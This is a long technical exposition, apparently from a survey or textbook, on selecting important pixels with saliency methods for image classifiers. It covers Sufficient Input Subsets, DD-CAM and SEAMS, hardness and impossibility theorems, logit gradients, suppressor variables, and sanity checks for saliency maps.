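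Selvaraju and colleagues also finish by keeping one connected piece, drawing their box around the largest segment left after the 15% cut. In a photograph of two ladybugs sitting apart, this step would discard one of them even if the map had marked both.

Thresholding at a fraction of the maximum score is sensitive to a single extreme value. If 99 pixels score 1 and one scores 10, a threshold at 15% of the maximum is 1.5, which keeps only the extreme pixel. If that pixel scored 5 instead, the threshold would be 0.75, which would keep all 100 pixels. Top-k selection avoids this problem, but it returns k pixels even from a map of pure noise.

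Kim and colleagues blur the averaged map before selecting the top k pixels, which lowers isolated high scores and raises the scores of pixels with high-scoring neighbours. They set k to the number of pixels in the object that the classifier is known to use. In their artificial images of 64 × 64 pixels, the larger of two boxes has 100 pixels and the smaller has 16. Matching k to the object makes the comparison between methods fair, but someone explaining an ordinary photograph doesn't know that number. Selecting only the top pixels can also make a method look better than it is, because it hides high scores elsewhere in the image. If the larger box scores 0.9 throughout and an irrelevant letter scores 0.8, the top 100 pixels are exactly the box. Kim and colleagues therefore also report the share of the total score that falls on each object.

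### Why the highest scores can make a poor set

Better choices of channel, sign and threshold do not solve the problem that a pixel's usefulness may depend on which other pixels are already in the set.

In a simple example, an image has three pixels, a, b and c, each with the value 1, and the baseline is 0. The classifier computes f = 2 max(a, b) + c and labels the image "yes" when f is at least 2.

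| Pixels kept | f | Label |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 3 | yes |
| b, c | 3 | yes |
| a, c | 3 | yes |
| a, b | 2 | yes |
| a | 2 | yes |
| b | 2 | yes |
| c | 1 | no |

Occluding one pixel at a time gives a and b a score of 0 and c a score of 1, so c ranks first. But c alone does not produce the label, while either a or b alone does. As with the two ladybugs, occluding a or b does not change the label because the other remains visible.

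Two more elaborate scoring rules, Shapley values and RISE, both leave the three pixels tied. Each pixel has a Shapley value of 1, since a contributes 2 when it is added before b and nothing when it is added after. RISE averages over all eight masks and gives each pixel 2.5. A user who breaks the tie at random picks the useless pixel a third of the time.

Redundant pixels can also rank too high. If the function is instead 3 max(a, b) + c and the required score is 4, the Shapley values of a, b and c are 1.5, 1.5 and 1. The top two pixels are then a and b, which score only 3 together because they provide the same evidence. Either of them with c would score 4.

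Carter and colleagues found the same weakness in trained networks, mostly with text. One of their networks predicts a beer's aroma rating from the writer's review. They ranked the words by Integrated Gradients, by LIME and by removing one word at a time, then kept as many of the top words as their own method needed to hold the predicted rating above a high threshold. The prediction from these words alone often fell far below the threshold. When they added more words in rank order until the prediction recovered, the selections became much longer.

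### Removing pixels and scoring again

Carter and colleagues propose a method called Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS). It needs only the classifier's outputs and a threshold τ that an output must reach to count as the decision, and it replaces dropped pixels with their average value in the data. They found that replacing pixels with zeros disturbed the predictions more than using averages did.

The procedure starts from the full image and repeatedly removes the pixel whose removal leaves the output highest, testing all the remaining pixels again each time. Once every pixel is gone, it ranks them by order of removal, with the last pixel removed ranked first. It then puts pixels back in rank order until the output reaches τ.

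In the three-pixel picture, with τ = 2, the first step can remove either a or b without lowering the output. Suppose it removes b. Then a is no longer redundant, because removing it would lower the output to 1, while removing c would leave it at 2. So c is removed next and a last. Restoring a gives an output of 2, so the set {a} is complete. Occlusion ranked c first because it never measures the effect of removing a pixel after b is gone.

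SIS then permanently masks a, repeats the search among the other pixels and finds {b}. Only c remains, and the search ends because the output for c alone is 1, which is below τ. The resulting sets share no pixels, and each is sufficient by itself. In the photograph of two ladybugs, one set could show one ladybug and a second set the other. If the label depended on both ladybugs, a single set would contain parts of both.

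The procedure removes pixels until the image is empty because the output can fall below τ and rise again as removal continues. Carter and colleagues observed such dips on handwritten digits. Stopping at the first dip would leave a larger set than necessary.

The procedure guarantees that removing any single pixel from a finished set pushes the output below τ. When the search reached this set while removing pixels, it next removed the one whose loss lowered the output least. The resulting set was already insufficient, or the rebuilding would have stopped there, and removing any other pixel would have lowered the output at least as much. The finished set may not be the smallest possible one, which is much harder to find. SIS returns nothing if the average image already gets the label, because no particular pixels are then needed to explain it.

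The drawback of this method is the number of passes it needs through the classifier. For an image with p pixels, selecting one set takes p + (p − 1) + … + 1 = p(p + 1)/2 passes, which is about 308,000 for a digit of 28 × 28 pixels and about 1.26 billion for a photograph of 224 × 224. Many of these passes can run in parallel, but the total stays the same. For ImageNet photographs, *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses a version that removes pixels in batches and uses gradients to choose them.

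### Adding pixels

A search can also run in the other direction, starting from a blank image and adding whichever pixel raises the output most. On the three-pixel picture, this works in one step. The search picks a, which raises the output by 2, over c, which raises it by only 1, and stops at {a}.

Greedy selection works because f is *submodular*, meaning it has diminishing returns. A pixel never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. If f also never falls when a pixel is added, then adding the best remaining pixel k times achieves at least 63% of the gain from the best set of k pixels. *Less is More* (Ruoyu Chen and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea by treating attribution as the choice of a few image regions under a submodular objective.

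A classifier's score need not have diminishing returns. Suppose f = 3 min(p, q) + r, all three pixels are 1, and the label requires a score of at least 3. Neither p nor q on its own adds anything to a blank image, so the upward search takes r first and needs all three pixels to reach the threshold. The downward search drops r first and finds {p, q}. Carter and colleagues prefer to work downwards because each pixel is then tested alongside the others its effect might depend on.

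Another remedy is to measure how pixels combine. The simplest *interaction* between two pixels is the gain from both together minus the gains from each alone. In the first example it is 2 − 2 − 2 = −2 for a and b, which marks them as redundant, and 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 for a and c. For p and q it is 3 − 0 − 0 = 3. Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera used such terms to choose image patches in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (2024). An image with p pixels has p(p − 1)/2 pairs, so measuring every pair takes about as much computation as one SIS search.

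### Choosing groups instead of pixels

Grouping pixels into superpixels gives all these searches fewer units to test, which sharply reduces the number of passes they need. Removing 80 superpixels one at a time takes 3,240 passes, compared with 1.26 billion for individual pixels. However, the selection can then contain only whole superpixels, which average about 630 pixels. Selecting a small watermark also selects hundreds of neighbouring pixels, and a viewer can't tell which pixels mattered.

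Superpixels can also clean up a finished saliency map, but this requires combining the pixel scores in each group into one number. Summing the scores favours large groups, such as a stretch of sky. For example, a group of 1,000 pixels with an average score of 0.2 has a sum of 200, while a group of 200 pixels with an average of 0.5 has a sum of only 100, so the smaller group ranks higher by average but lower by sum.

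*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) saves passes by testing many units at once. The units are the feature maps of a convolutional network or the patches of a vision transformer, and the method removes a unit by setting its internal values to zero near the end of the network. It is based on *delta debugging*, which programmers use to reduce a file that crashes a program to the few lines responsible. DD-CAM reduces the set of units in the same way, while keeping the label unchanged.

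In their example there are eight units, and the label depends on units 2 and 4. The program switches off units 1 to 4, and the label changes. It then switches off units 5 to 8 instead, and the label stays the same, so it discards these four after two tests. Switching off either half of the remaining four changes the label, so the program tests single units and discards unit 1. It splits the remaining three but can't discard any part, so it returns to single units and discards unit 3. Neither unit 2 nor unit 4 can be removed without changing the label, and the search ends after 11 tests. Removing one unit at a time, as SIS does, would have taken 36.

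The result is *1-minimal*, meaning that removing any one unit changes the label. As with SIS, a smaller set may exist. For example, if unit 1 alone is enough to produce the label, and so are units 2 and 3 together, then {2, 3} is 1-minimal even though {1} is half the size.

For networks that end by adding up the contributions of their feature maps, Khadka and colleagues test each map once, in sequence, and state that the guarantee still holds. But it can fail when some contributions are negative. Suppose three maps add 2, 2 and −3 to the lead of "dog" over the next class, for a total lead of 1. Removing either the first or the second map would make the lead negative, so both stay. Removing the third raises the lead to 4, so the program removes it. It could now remove either of the remaining maps as well, but it has already tested both and does not test them again. A second pass would fix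 this.

DD-CAM weights each selected unit's map by how much the class logit falls without that unit, then adds up the weighted maps and enlarges the result to the size of the image. A user who needs a set of pixels must still choose a threshold, and the guarantee applies only to the internal units. On 1,000 chest X-rays with boxes drawn by radiologists, DD-CAM's regions had an average overlap of 0.26 with the boxes (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.18 for the best of seven other methods. DD-CAM took 1.5 to 1.9 seconds per image on ImageNet photographs, compared with a few hundredths of a second for Grad-CAM.

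### Optimised masks

A program can treat the mask as an image and use gradients to improve all its values together, instead of testing sets of pixels one by one. Fong and Vedaldi's soft masks make this possible. Keeping the mask small is difficult, because a penalty on its size makes the result depend on how heavily that penalty is weighted relative to the class score.

The extremal perturbations method, which Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi introduced in 2019, fixes the mask's area in advance and searches for the smooth mask of that area with the highest class score. To enforce the area, the method sorts the mask values and compares them with a target list of zeros and ones. If two of four pixels may stay, the target is (0, 0, 1, 1). For a mask with sorted values 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 1, the penalty is the sum of the squared differences, 0.14, which the method tries to reduce to 0. Repeating the search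 for several areas shows which is the smallest that keeps the class score high enough.

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, do without the sorting. Their method, SEAMS, learns the size of the mask along with its shape. Each pixel has a positive number u_i, and the mask is

M_i = α u_i / mean(u), cut off at 1

The budget α caps the average of the mask. With u = (6, 1, 0.5, 0.5) and α = 0.5, the formula gives 1.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, and the cut-off reduces the first value to 1. Raising one u_i lowers the mask at every other pixel. In practice most values end up close to 0 or 1, so the final mask is nearly a set of chosen pixels.

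At each step the program fills the dropped pixels with a mixture of a blurred copy of the photograph and a heavily distorted copy. It shifts, crops and recolours the result a little, runs the network and compares the output with the output for the original photograph:

loss = average squared difference between the outputs + 2α

The first term favours masks that preserve the output, and the second favours small ones.

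The output that SEAMS preserves can be a class probability or one of the network's internal summaries of the image, and the choice affects the size of the mask. On ten photographs and a small vision transformer, the budget settled at 1.7% of the image, or about 850 pixels, when SEAMS preserved the class probability. It settled at 8.6% when SEAMS preserved the vector that summarises the whole image, which holds more information than a single class probability.

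These small figures depend on what fills the dropped pixels. The distorted copy's share of a fully dropped pixel equals α, so at a budget of 1.7% the filling is more than 98% blur, and the classifier still receives the scene's rough layout and colours. Trędowicz and colleagues therefore describe the masks as sufficient together with the filling. The same 850 pixels might well be insufficient on a plain grey background.

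Because SEAMS searches for one small mask, it tends to mark only one or a few strawberries in a basket. SIS would go on to report further sets of pixels. A strawberry that SEAMS leaves unmarked may be as good evidence for the class as a marked one.

In one test, Trędowicz and colleagues kept the 10% of pixels that each method ranked highest and filled in the rest from neighbouring values. On ViT-B/16, the average probability of the original class was 74% for SEAMS, 56% for DAVE, 51% for Integrated Gradients and 24% for extremal perturbations. Optimising a mask as a whole, as extremal perturbations does, therefore does not guarantee a better selection. However, the test fills in pixels differently from the optimisation, and it fixes the selection at 10% of pixels regardless of the mask's original size.

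The imposed size also affects SEAMS. On 100 photographs, its result fell from 79.6% after 50 optimisation steps to 73.1% after 500. The longer search produces a smaller mask and ranks fewer pixels, so much of the 10% has to come from pixels it hardly distinguished from one another. A good set of 2% of the pixels is therefore a poor guide to the best 10%. SEAMS took 5 seconds per image for 50 steps and 49 seconds for 500, compared with about 1 second for DAVE.

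### One set for a whole dataset

Saliency scores can also be used for traditional feature selection, which keeps the same pixel positions for every image. In *A Scalable Saliency-Based Feature Selection Method with Instance Level Information*, Cancela, Bolón-Canedo and colleagues (2019) add up each feature's scores over the training images and rescale the totals so that each class has equal weight. They then rank the features, drop the lowest, retrain the classifier on the rest and repeat the cycle.

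Images that the classifier gets wrong would add misleading scores to the sum. Cancela and colleagues therefore replace the gradient of the logit with the gradient of −log(1 − P_c), where c is the true class and P_c its probability. For a softmax classifier, this equals P_c times the difference between the gradient of the true class's logit and the weighted average gradient of the other logits. An image whose true class gets a probability of 0.9 counts ninety times as much as one with 0.01, if that difference is similar for both images.

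Their results on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits show how much the repetition matters. When a small convolutional network ranked all the pixels once, a larger network trained on the top 39 reached 89.8% accuracy. Accuracy with 39 pixels rose to 97.1% when the program kept 90% of the features in each round and computed new scores before the next cut, which takes about 29 rounds of training. With 392 pixels, the two procedures were almost equally accurate, at 99.5% and 99.6%. Cancela and colleagues attribute the gain to redundancy, because removing some pixels makes others that carried the same information more important. Removing b raised the importance of a for the same reason.

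Fixed pixel positions work less well when objects appear in different places from image to image. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each feature is a single colour value, so the selection may keep a pixel's red value and drop its blue one. With the same small network as the ranker and repeated cuts, 5% of the features gave 63.5% accuracy and half gave 91.5%.

The accuracy figures also measure something different from the earlier tests. SIS, DD-CAM and SEAMS keep the classifier fixed and look for pixels that preserve its output. Here a new classifier learns from the selected positions, and it may use them in ways the original did not. High accuracy is evidence that the positions are informative about the class, but it does little to explain why the original classifier gave any particular image its label.

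## What has been proved about selecting pixels

Neither SIS nor DD-CAM is guaranteed to find the smallest sufficient set. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) prove that no fast method can find the smallest set for every neural network, assuming the widely held conjecture that P ≠ NP. Other proofs limit what a high score can mean.

### The smallest sufficient set

Whether a set of pixels is sufficient depends on what replaces the dropped pixels. Bassan and colleagues distinguish three forms of sufficiency. A set is *baseline sufficient* if the label stays the same when the replacements come from one fixed image, such as a black one. It is *probabilistically sufficient* if the label stays the same with probability at least 1 − δ when the replacements are drawn at random from a stated distribution, conditional on the kept pixels. It is *robustly sufficient* if the label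 stays the same for every replacement in a stated range, such as all values within ε of the original ones.

Suppose a classifier takes an image of four pixels, each 0 or 1, and outputs "yes" if the first pixel is 1 and the other three are not all 1. It outputs "yes" for the image (1, 0, 0, 0).

| Form of sufficiency | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|
| Baseline, all 0 | the first pixel |
| Baseline, all 1 | any one of the other three |
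| Probabilistic, fair coin for each pixel, δ = 0.2 | the first pixel (the label survives with probability 7/8) |
| Probabilistic, fair coin for each pixel, δ = 0.1 | the first pixel and any one other |
| Robust, all fillings of 0s and 1s | the first pixel and any one other |

With the all-1 baseline, the first pixel is unnecessary because the baseline supplies its value.

Trying every set works for four pixels, but a 784-pixel image of a digit has about 2 × 10²² sets of ten pixels. In complexity theory, a method is fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. A yes-or-no question is in the class *NP* if a computer can check a proposed solution fast. The question of whether there is a baseline sufficient set of at most k pixels is in NP, because checking a proposed set takes one forward pass. Bassan and colleagues prove that this question is *NP-complete*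 for ReLU networks, so a fast method for answering it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP.

The other two forms are probably harder still, because even checking a proposed set is difficult. Checking robust sufficiency requires showing that no filling changes the label. The selection problem for this form is complete for Σ₂^P, the class of questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every response?" Checking probabilistic sufficiency requires determining what share of the fillings keep the label. The selection problem for this form is NP^PP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that combines a search with this kind of counting.

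The proof for baseline sufficiency is short. It starts from a standard NP-complete problem: given a logical formula φ with n true-or-false variables, is there an assignment that makes it true? Let each variable be a pixel, white (1) for true and black (0) for false. If the all-white image makes φ true, the question is settled. If not, build a network that outputs "yes" when

φ is true, or all n pixels are white.

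ReLUs can compute this. For example, ReLU(a + b − 1) equals 1 only if a and b are both 1. The network labels the all-white image "yes" because of the second condition. Keeping fewer than n pixels and filling the rest with black makes that condition fail, so the label stays "yes" only if the new image makes φ true. A sufficient set smaller than the whole image therefore exists exactly when φ has a solution. Even deciding whether any pixel can be dropped, alone or with others, is as hard as solving φ.

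A second theorem also rules out useful guarantees of finding a set close in size to the smallest. Selecting all n pixels always gives a set within a factor of n of the smallest non-empty set. For the baseline and probabilistic forms, Bassan and colleagues state that guaranteeing a factor of n^(1−ε), for any ε above 0, is NP-hard. For the robust form, guaranteeing a factor of n^(½−ε) is Σ₂^P-hard.

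Their derivation of the baseline part has a gap. It starts from the problem of finding the largest clique in a graph, meaning the largest group of points that are all connected to each other. The sufficient set corresponds to the points outside the clique, but a good approximation to that set can give a very poor approximation to the clique. For example, if the largest clique has 50 of 100 points, the smallest sufficient set has the other 50. A set of 99 points is within a factor of two of that size, yet it leaves a clique of only one point.

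Padding the earlier construction proves that the theorem still holds. We can add 990 dummy pixels to a formula with ten variables and make the second condition require all 1,000 pixels to be white. The smallest sufficient set then has at most ten pixels if the formula has a solution and 1,000 if it has none, so even a rough approximation of its size would be enough to tell whether a solution exists. Adding more dummy pixels widens the gap to any factor of the form n^(1−ε).

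Barceló and colleagues proved the robust result in 2020 for pixels that are either 0 or 1, and Wäldchen, Macdonald, Hauch and Kutyniok proved hardness for the probabilistic form in 2021, also with binary inputs. Bassan and colleagues extend the robust result to grey pixels by adding units that compute | |x − ½| − ½ | for each pixel x. This quantity is 0 only when x is 0 or 1, and the network outputs the original label whenever it is positive for any pixel. Grey fillings therefore never change the label, so the proof for binary pixels still applies.

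All these are worst-case results. The networks in the proofs encode logic puzzles, and a network trained on photographs may be much easier to explain. Bassan and colleagues say that the theorems do not directly apply to the running time of heuristic methods. In the baseline form, SIS finds only a set from which no pixel can be removed, which takes a lot of computation but is feasible. Robust sufficiency is harder to handle in practice, since checking even one set requires a proof about every possible filling, and researchers have managed this mainly for small networks. Bassan and colleagues respond by training networks to output a sufficient set together with the label.

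### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

A user who does not need the smallest set may only want to know whether a high-scoring pixel is influential. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large family of scores, the user cannot judge this from the scores better than chance without knowing more about the classifier. Scores in this family are both complete and linear. Complete scores add up to the change in output from the baseline to the image. Scores are linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions, one per pixel, each pixel gets the score that its own function would give it. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

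The proof rests on bending a function where the user is not looking. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, the baseline is 0, and the user wants to know whether brightening the pixel slightly raises the output. Here are two classifiers that depend on this pixel alone, with straight lines between the listed points:

| Pixel value | Output of classifier A | Output of classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
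| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 (the image) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

By completeness, the score must be 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in both cases, even though brightening the pixel raises A's output and lowers B's. Changing the output at the baseline to 0.5 − φ would give the pixel any desired score φ without affecting the classifier's behaviour near 0.5. Linearity extends the example to whole images, because the pixel keeps this score in a classifier that ignores all other pixels.

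Bilodeau and colleagues state the theorem in terms of a test that sees only the pixel's score and must choose between two kinds of behaviour, such as "rises" and "falls". Its *specificity* is the chance of a correct answer for the least favourable classifier of the first kind, and its *sensitivity* is the same for the second kind. For every such test,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and no test does better overall. The theorem applies to families of classifiers flexible enough to include bent functions like those above, such as ReLU networks. The baseline must also lie at least partly outside the range of changes that interests the user. A black baseline meets this condition for any pixel much brighter than black.

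In top-k selection, a high Integrated Gradients score therefore does not prove that a pixel influences the classifier's output, and a score of zero does not rule it out. The scores still describe how the output differs from the baseline output.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because trained networks may not resemble the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. On three image datasets, all the methods performed close to chance, both at predicting whether a higher value would raise the output and at finding the features to which the output was most sensitive. These methods included the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover and which sometimes did much better on tabular data. However, changing one pixel has little effect on an image classifier's output, and with smaller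 changes the output sometimes stayed the same at the computer's numerical precision. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about selections of many pixels.

Despite the theorem, all the tested methods recover the classifier's behaviour if it is linear. For sufficiently small changes, the plain gradient is enough to answer the question perfectly, because it measures the slope at the image and ignores the baseline. A user can also change the pixel and run the classifier again. Suppose the output never changes faster than the pixel value, and the user wants to detect an effect of 0.01 on the output within a pixel change of 0.05. The formula in Bilodeau and colleagues' paper then gives n random trials on one pixel a success probability of at least 1 − 0.6ⁿ, which is 92% for five trials. For ten pixels changed together, such as those of a small watermark, a success rate above 90% takes roughly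 20,000 trials.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a version checked in the proof assistant Lean, that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (ordering every pair of features) when features are strongly correlated. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often nearly identical, so one network may rely on the left pixel while another, equally accurate network relies on the right. Being faithful to both networks means reversing the pixels' order between them, which makes the ranking unstable. The only way to avoid this conflict is to rank the pixels as tied, but top-k selection must still break the tie if there is room for only one of them.

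### Logits that shift together

The plain gradient escapes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem but has a different weakness if the user takes it from a logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function of the image, g(x), to every logit. The probabilities stay the same, while the gradient changes:

exp(S_c + g) / Σ_j exp(S_j + g) = e^g exp(S_c) / (e^g Σ_j exp(S_j)) = P_c

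∇(S_c + g) = ∇S_c + ∇g

Since g is arbitrary, so is the new gradient. Suppose a whisker pixel has a slope of 2 for the "cat" logit and −1 for "dog", and a corner pixel has a slope of 0 for both. Adding five times the corner pixel's value to both logits gives it a slope of 5, so it now ranks first for "cat". The old and new classifiers still assign identical probabilities to every image. The shift also affects other scores computed from a single logit, including Integrated Gradients and occlusion.

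Taking the gradient of the probability solves this problem. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out the formula, which in the notation used above is

∇P_c = P_c (∇S_c − Σ_j P_j ∇S_j)

The bracket is the slope of one logit minus the weighted average of the slopes of all the logits. Adding ∇g to every slope changes both terms by the same amount, so it cancels. With a "cat" probability of 0.9, the whisker pixel scores 0.9 × (2 − 1.7) = 0.27 and the corner pixel scores 0, both before and after the shift. The shift also leaves the gradient of the difference between two logits unchanged.

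The drawback is that probability gradients shrink as the classifier becomes more confident. At a "cat" probability of 0.999, the whisker's score drops to about 0.003. For one gradient at one image, the top k pixels stay the same because all the scores shrink by the same factor, unless the numbers become too small for the computer to represent. Rules that average over several images are affected more, because confident predictions contribute little to the average. Lerma and Lucas's preliminary tests fit this account. Replacing the probability with its logarithm, which removes the factor P_c, made almost no visible difference to Grad-CAM but changed a variant that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline.

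They recommend logits for Grad-CAM and probabilities for path methods such as Integrated Gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found the opposite. Grad-CAM-type methods did better with probabilities, while gradient and path methods located the relevant region better with logits. The algebra shows that logit gradients can mislead, but not how often training produces a harmful g.

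Srinivas and Fleuret also tried to explain why logit gradients often look sensible. One can read exp(S_c(x)) as an unscaled estimate of how common the image x is among pictures of class c. The gradient then shows which changes would make the picture more typical of its class, which may have little to do with how the classifier tells classes apart. To test this, they trained some networks to make the estimate more realistic and another to make it less so. They then replaced the lowest-scoring pixels with the image's mean value and measured the remaining accuracy. Gradients from the networks with better estimates identified unimportant pixels more reliably. They even identified the pixels unimportant to a standard network better than that network's own gradients did.

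Probability gradients are not fully reliable either. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a tiny, rapid oscillation to a function can change its slopes drastically while hardly changing its values. For example, adding 0.001 sin(10,000x) changes the values by at most 0.001 but the slopes by up to 10.

### Pixels that only cancel noise

Even a correct gradient of a perfect classifier can give a high score to a pixel that carries no information about the class, such as the wall in the moth example. Write x₁ for the wing, x₂ for the wall and "noise" for the lamp level:

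x₁ = signal + noise, x₂ = noise, so x₁ − x₂ = signal

The two pixels get weights of equal size here, but the suppressor variable, x₂, can also get the larger one. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* analyses a general version in which the noise in the two pixels has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best linear estimate of the noise in x₁, given x₂, is c(s₁/s₂)x₂. The best classifier subtracts this estimate, so its output is proportional to

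x₁ − c(s₁/s₂)x₂

Suppose dark paint makes the wall pixel show only a third of the lamp level. To cancel the lamp's effect, the classifier must then subtract three times the wall pixel from the wing pixel. The gradient therefore ranks the wall pixel first, and a user who keeps only the top pixel keeps one that contains no information about the moth. Selecting only the highest-scoring pixels thus doesn't guarantee that the uninformative ones are removed.

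Most of the scoring rules have the same problem. For a linear classifier, LIME's coefficients are roughly proportional to the weights, and Integrated Gradients multiplies each weight by the pixel's difference from the baseline. SHAP normally does the same, with the average value as the baseline. A more careful version of SHAP fills hidden pixels with values that fit the visible ones, but the wall still gets a score because revealing it after the wing changes the expected output. Removal tests don't detect this error, since the classifier does make more mistakes without the wall.

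Rules that use the statistics of the training data can avoid this problem. The *Pattern* method scores each pixel by its covariance with the classifier's output. In the moth example, the output depends only on the signal, so its covariance with the wall pixel is 0. Haufe and colleagues report that newer versions extend the method to non-linear models and single images. The Merlin-Arthur classifiers are also designed to select informative pixels and have proved bounds on precision.

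The calculations are for a linear model with two features and normally distributed noise. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* acknowledges that real suppressors will rarely be completely independent of the class. But this simple counterexample is enough to show that a rule that assigns importance to the wall here cannot guarantee that the pixels it selects are informative.

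Wilming and colleagues accept that most saliency methods look for features that influence the model's decision. By that standard, selecting the wall is correct, because the classifier does use it. Haufe and colleagues question what "using a feature" means in such a case. Turning up the lamp brightens both pixels and leaves the output unchanged, while repainting the wall changes only the wall pixel and so changes the output. Gradients and masks change pixels separately, so their scores describe the effect of repainting. Those scores do not support reading the highlighted wall as evidence about moths, or concluding that the classifier is sensitive to lighting.

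The same ambiguity can arise when a translucent watermark lies over an animal. If the watermark is more common on dogs, a classifier may treat it as evidence for "dog". *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) notes that if the watermark is equally common on cats and dogs, the best classifier may still read it to subtract it from the animal underneath. The selected pixels could be identical in both cases, although only the first classifier has learned a shortcut.

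## Experiments in which the right answer is known

When a saliency map highlights a watermark, nobody can tell from the network's weights whether the watermark affected the label. Researchers therefore build test cases in which they control what the classifier can use, and compare the highlighted pixels with that known answer.

Regions that people consider important may differ from those a classifier uses, so they do not provide a known right answer. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compares saliency maps on eight datasets with regions that annotators marked or that foreground extraction isolated. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network that was trained to recognise baseball bats but may respond to the hitter and the glove. A map that correctly marked the glove would then score poorly.

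### Scrambling the network

A map that explains a network's decisions should change if the network loses everything it has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back towards the input, and recomputed the saliency maps after each step. Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed. Guided backpropagation, which passes a gradient back through a ReLU only if both the gradient and the unit's input are positive, gave nearly the same map throughout.

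Another test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of those labels. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps again differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier.

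Adebayo and colleagues explain this resemblance using a small network with a single 3 × 3 filter. The slope at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are switched on. In an even patch of sky, these ReLUs are all in the same state, so every pixel there has the same slope. At an edge, the pattern of active ReLUs changes, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random.

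For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depends on whether pixels are ranked by absolute or signed scores. After several blocks of layers were randomized, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the ranking by absolute score was similar to the original. With signed scores, the rank correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders) fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

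*A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) had criticised an earlier version of the test on this point. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical picture of a handwritten digit are black. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives them all a score of 0 in any network, and these shared zeros push the correlation between absolute scores close to 1. Among the remaining pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4, which is about the same as for two maps that each multiply the picture by random numbers. Bright pixels tend to get large products whatever the slopes are, so selecting the top pixels by absolute score will probably return some of the same pixels for a random network.

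Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of pictures can also make a sound method fail a sanity check. A standard digit picture contains only the digit, so a random network may respond to it just as a trained one does, and marking the digit would then be correct for both networks. They added random shapes to such pictures and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, each with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both marked the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.

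They obtained similar results with pairs of small photographs in which only one photograph determined the label. Their evidence is a set of example maps, which the reader must judge by eye. The maps show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, but not that it does so on ordinary photographs, where it failed the original test. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) makes the general point that such a result applies to a particular combination of method, network and task.

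Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking explanation methods by how much their maps change. This change is often measured with the structural similarity index, which compares two images patch by patch and depends on whether their values vary together. The values in two maps of independent noise do not, so a useless method that drew a new random map each time would score almost perfectly. Raw gradients benefit from their noisiness in the same way.

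Randomising the top layers also has a limited effect, because the layers below still respond strongly to the same parts of the picture. Suppose two groups with the same number of units feed into a unit with random weights, and every activation in the strong group is at least ten times as large as any in the weak group. A theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it at most about 3% of the time.

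Skip connections carry signals around a layer unchanged, so randomising that layer's weights may hardly affect the network's output. A faithful map should then hardly change either. Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but cannot be used to rank the methods that pass.

### Recoding the pixels

The opposite test changes the numbers in the picture while leaving the classifier's behaviour alone. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, add a constant picture m to every input and adjust the biases in the first layer to cancel it:

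new bias = old bias − w·m

Suppose a neuron computes 2x + 1 for a pixel coded from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If we subtract 1 from every pixel value and change the neuron to 2x + 3, its output is the same for every picture, and its slope is still 2. But gradient times input now gives a black pixel a score of −2 instead of 0, and a white pixel 0 instead of 2. If we select the pixel with the larger absolute score, we get the white one under the old code and the black one under the new.

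Kindermans and colleagues ran this test on a digit classifier with 98.3% accuracy. The gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps under both codes, as did PatternAttribution, which takes its reference point from the covariance in the data. Gradient times input and LRP gave different maps. By choosing m, the researchers could even make a chosen picture, such as a checkerboard, appear in the map of a digit.

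The result for Integrated Gradients depends on the baseline. A baseline of zeros is black under the old encoding and white under the new one, so the map changes. Using the lowest pixel value in the dataset keeps the baseline black, and the map stays the same. This fix fails when m is a checkerboard, because the baseline is uniform and so lacks the checkerboard added to the images.

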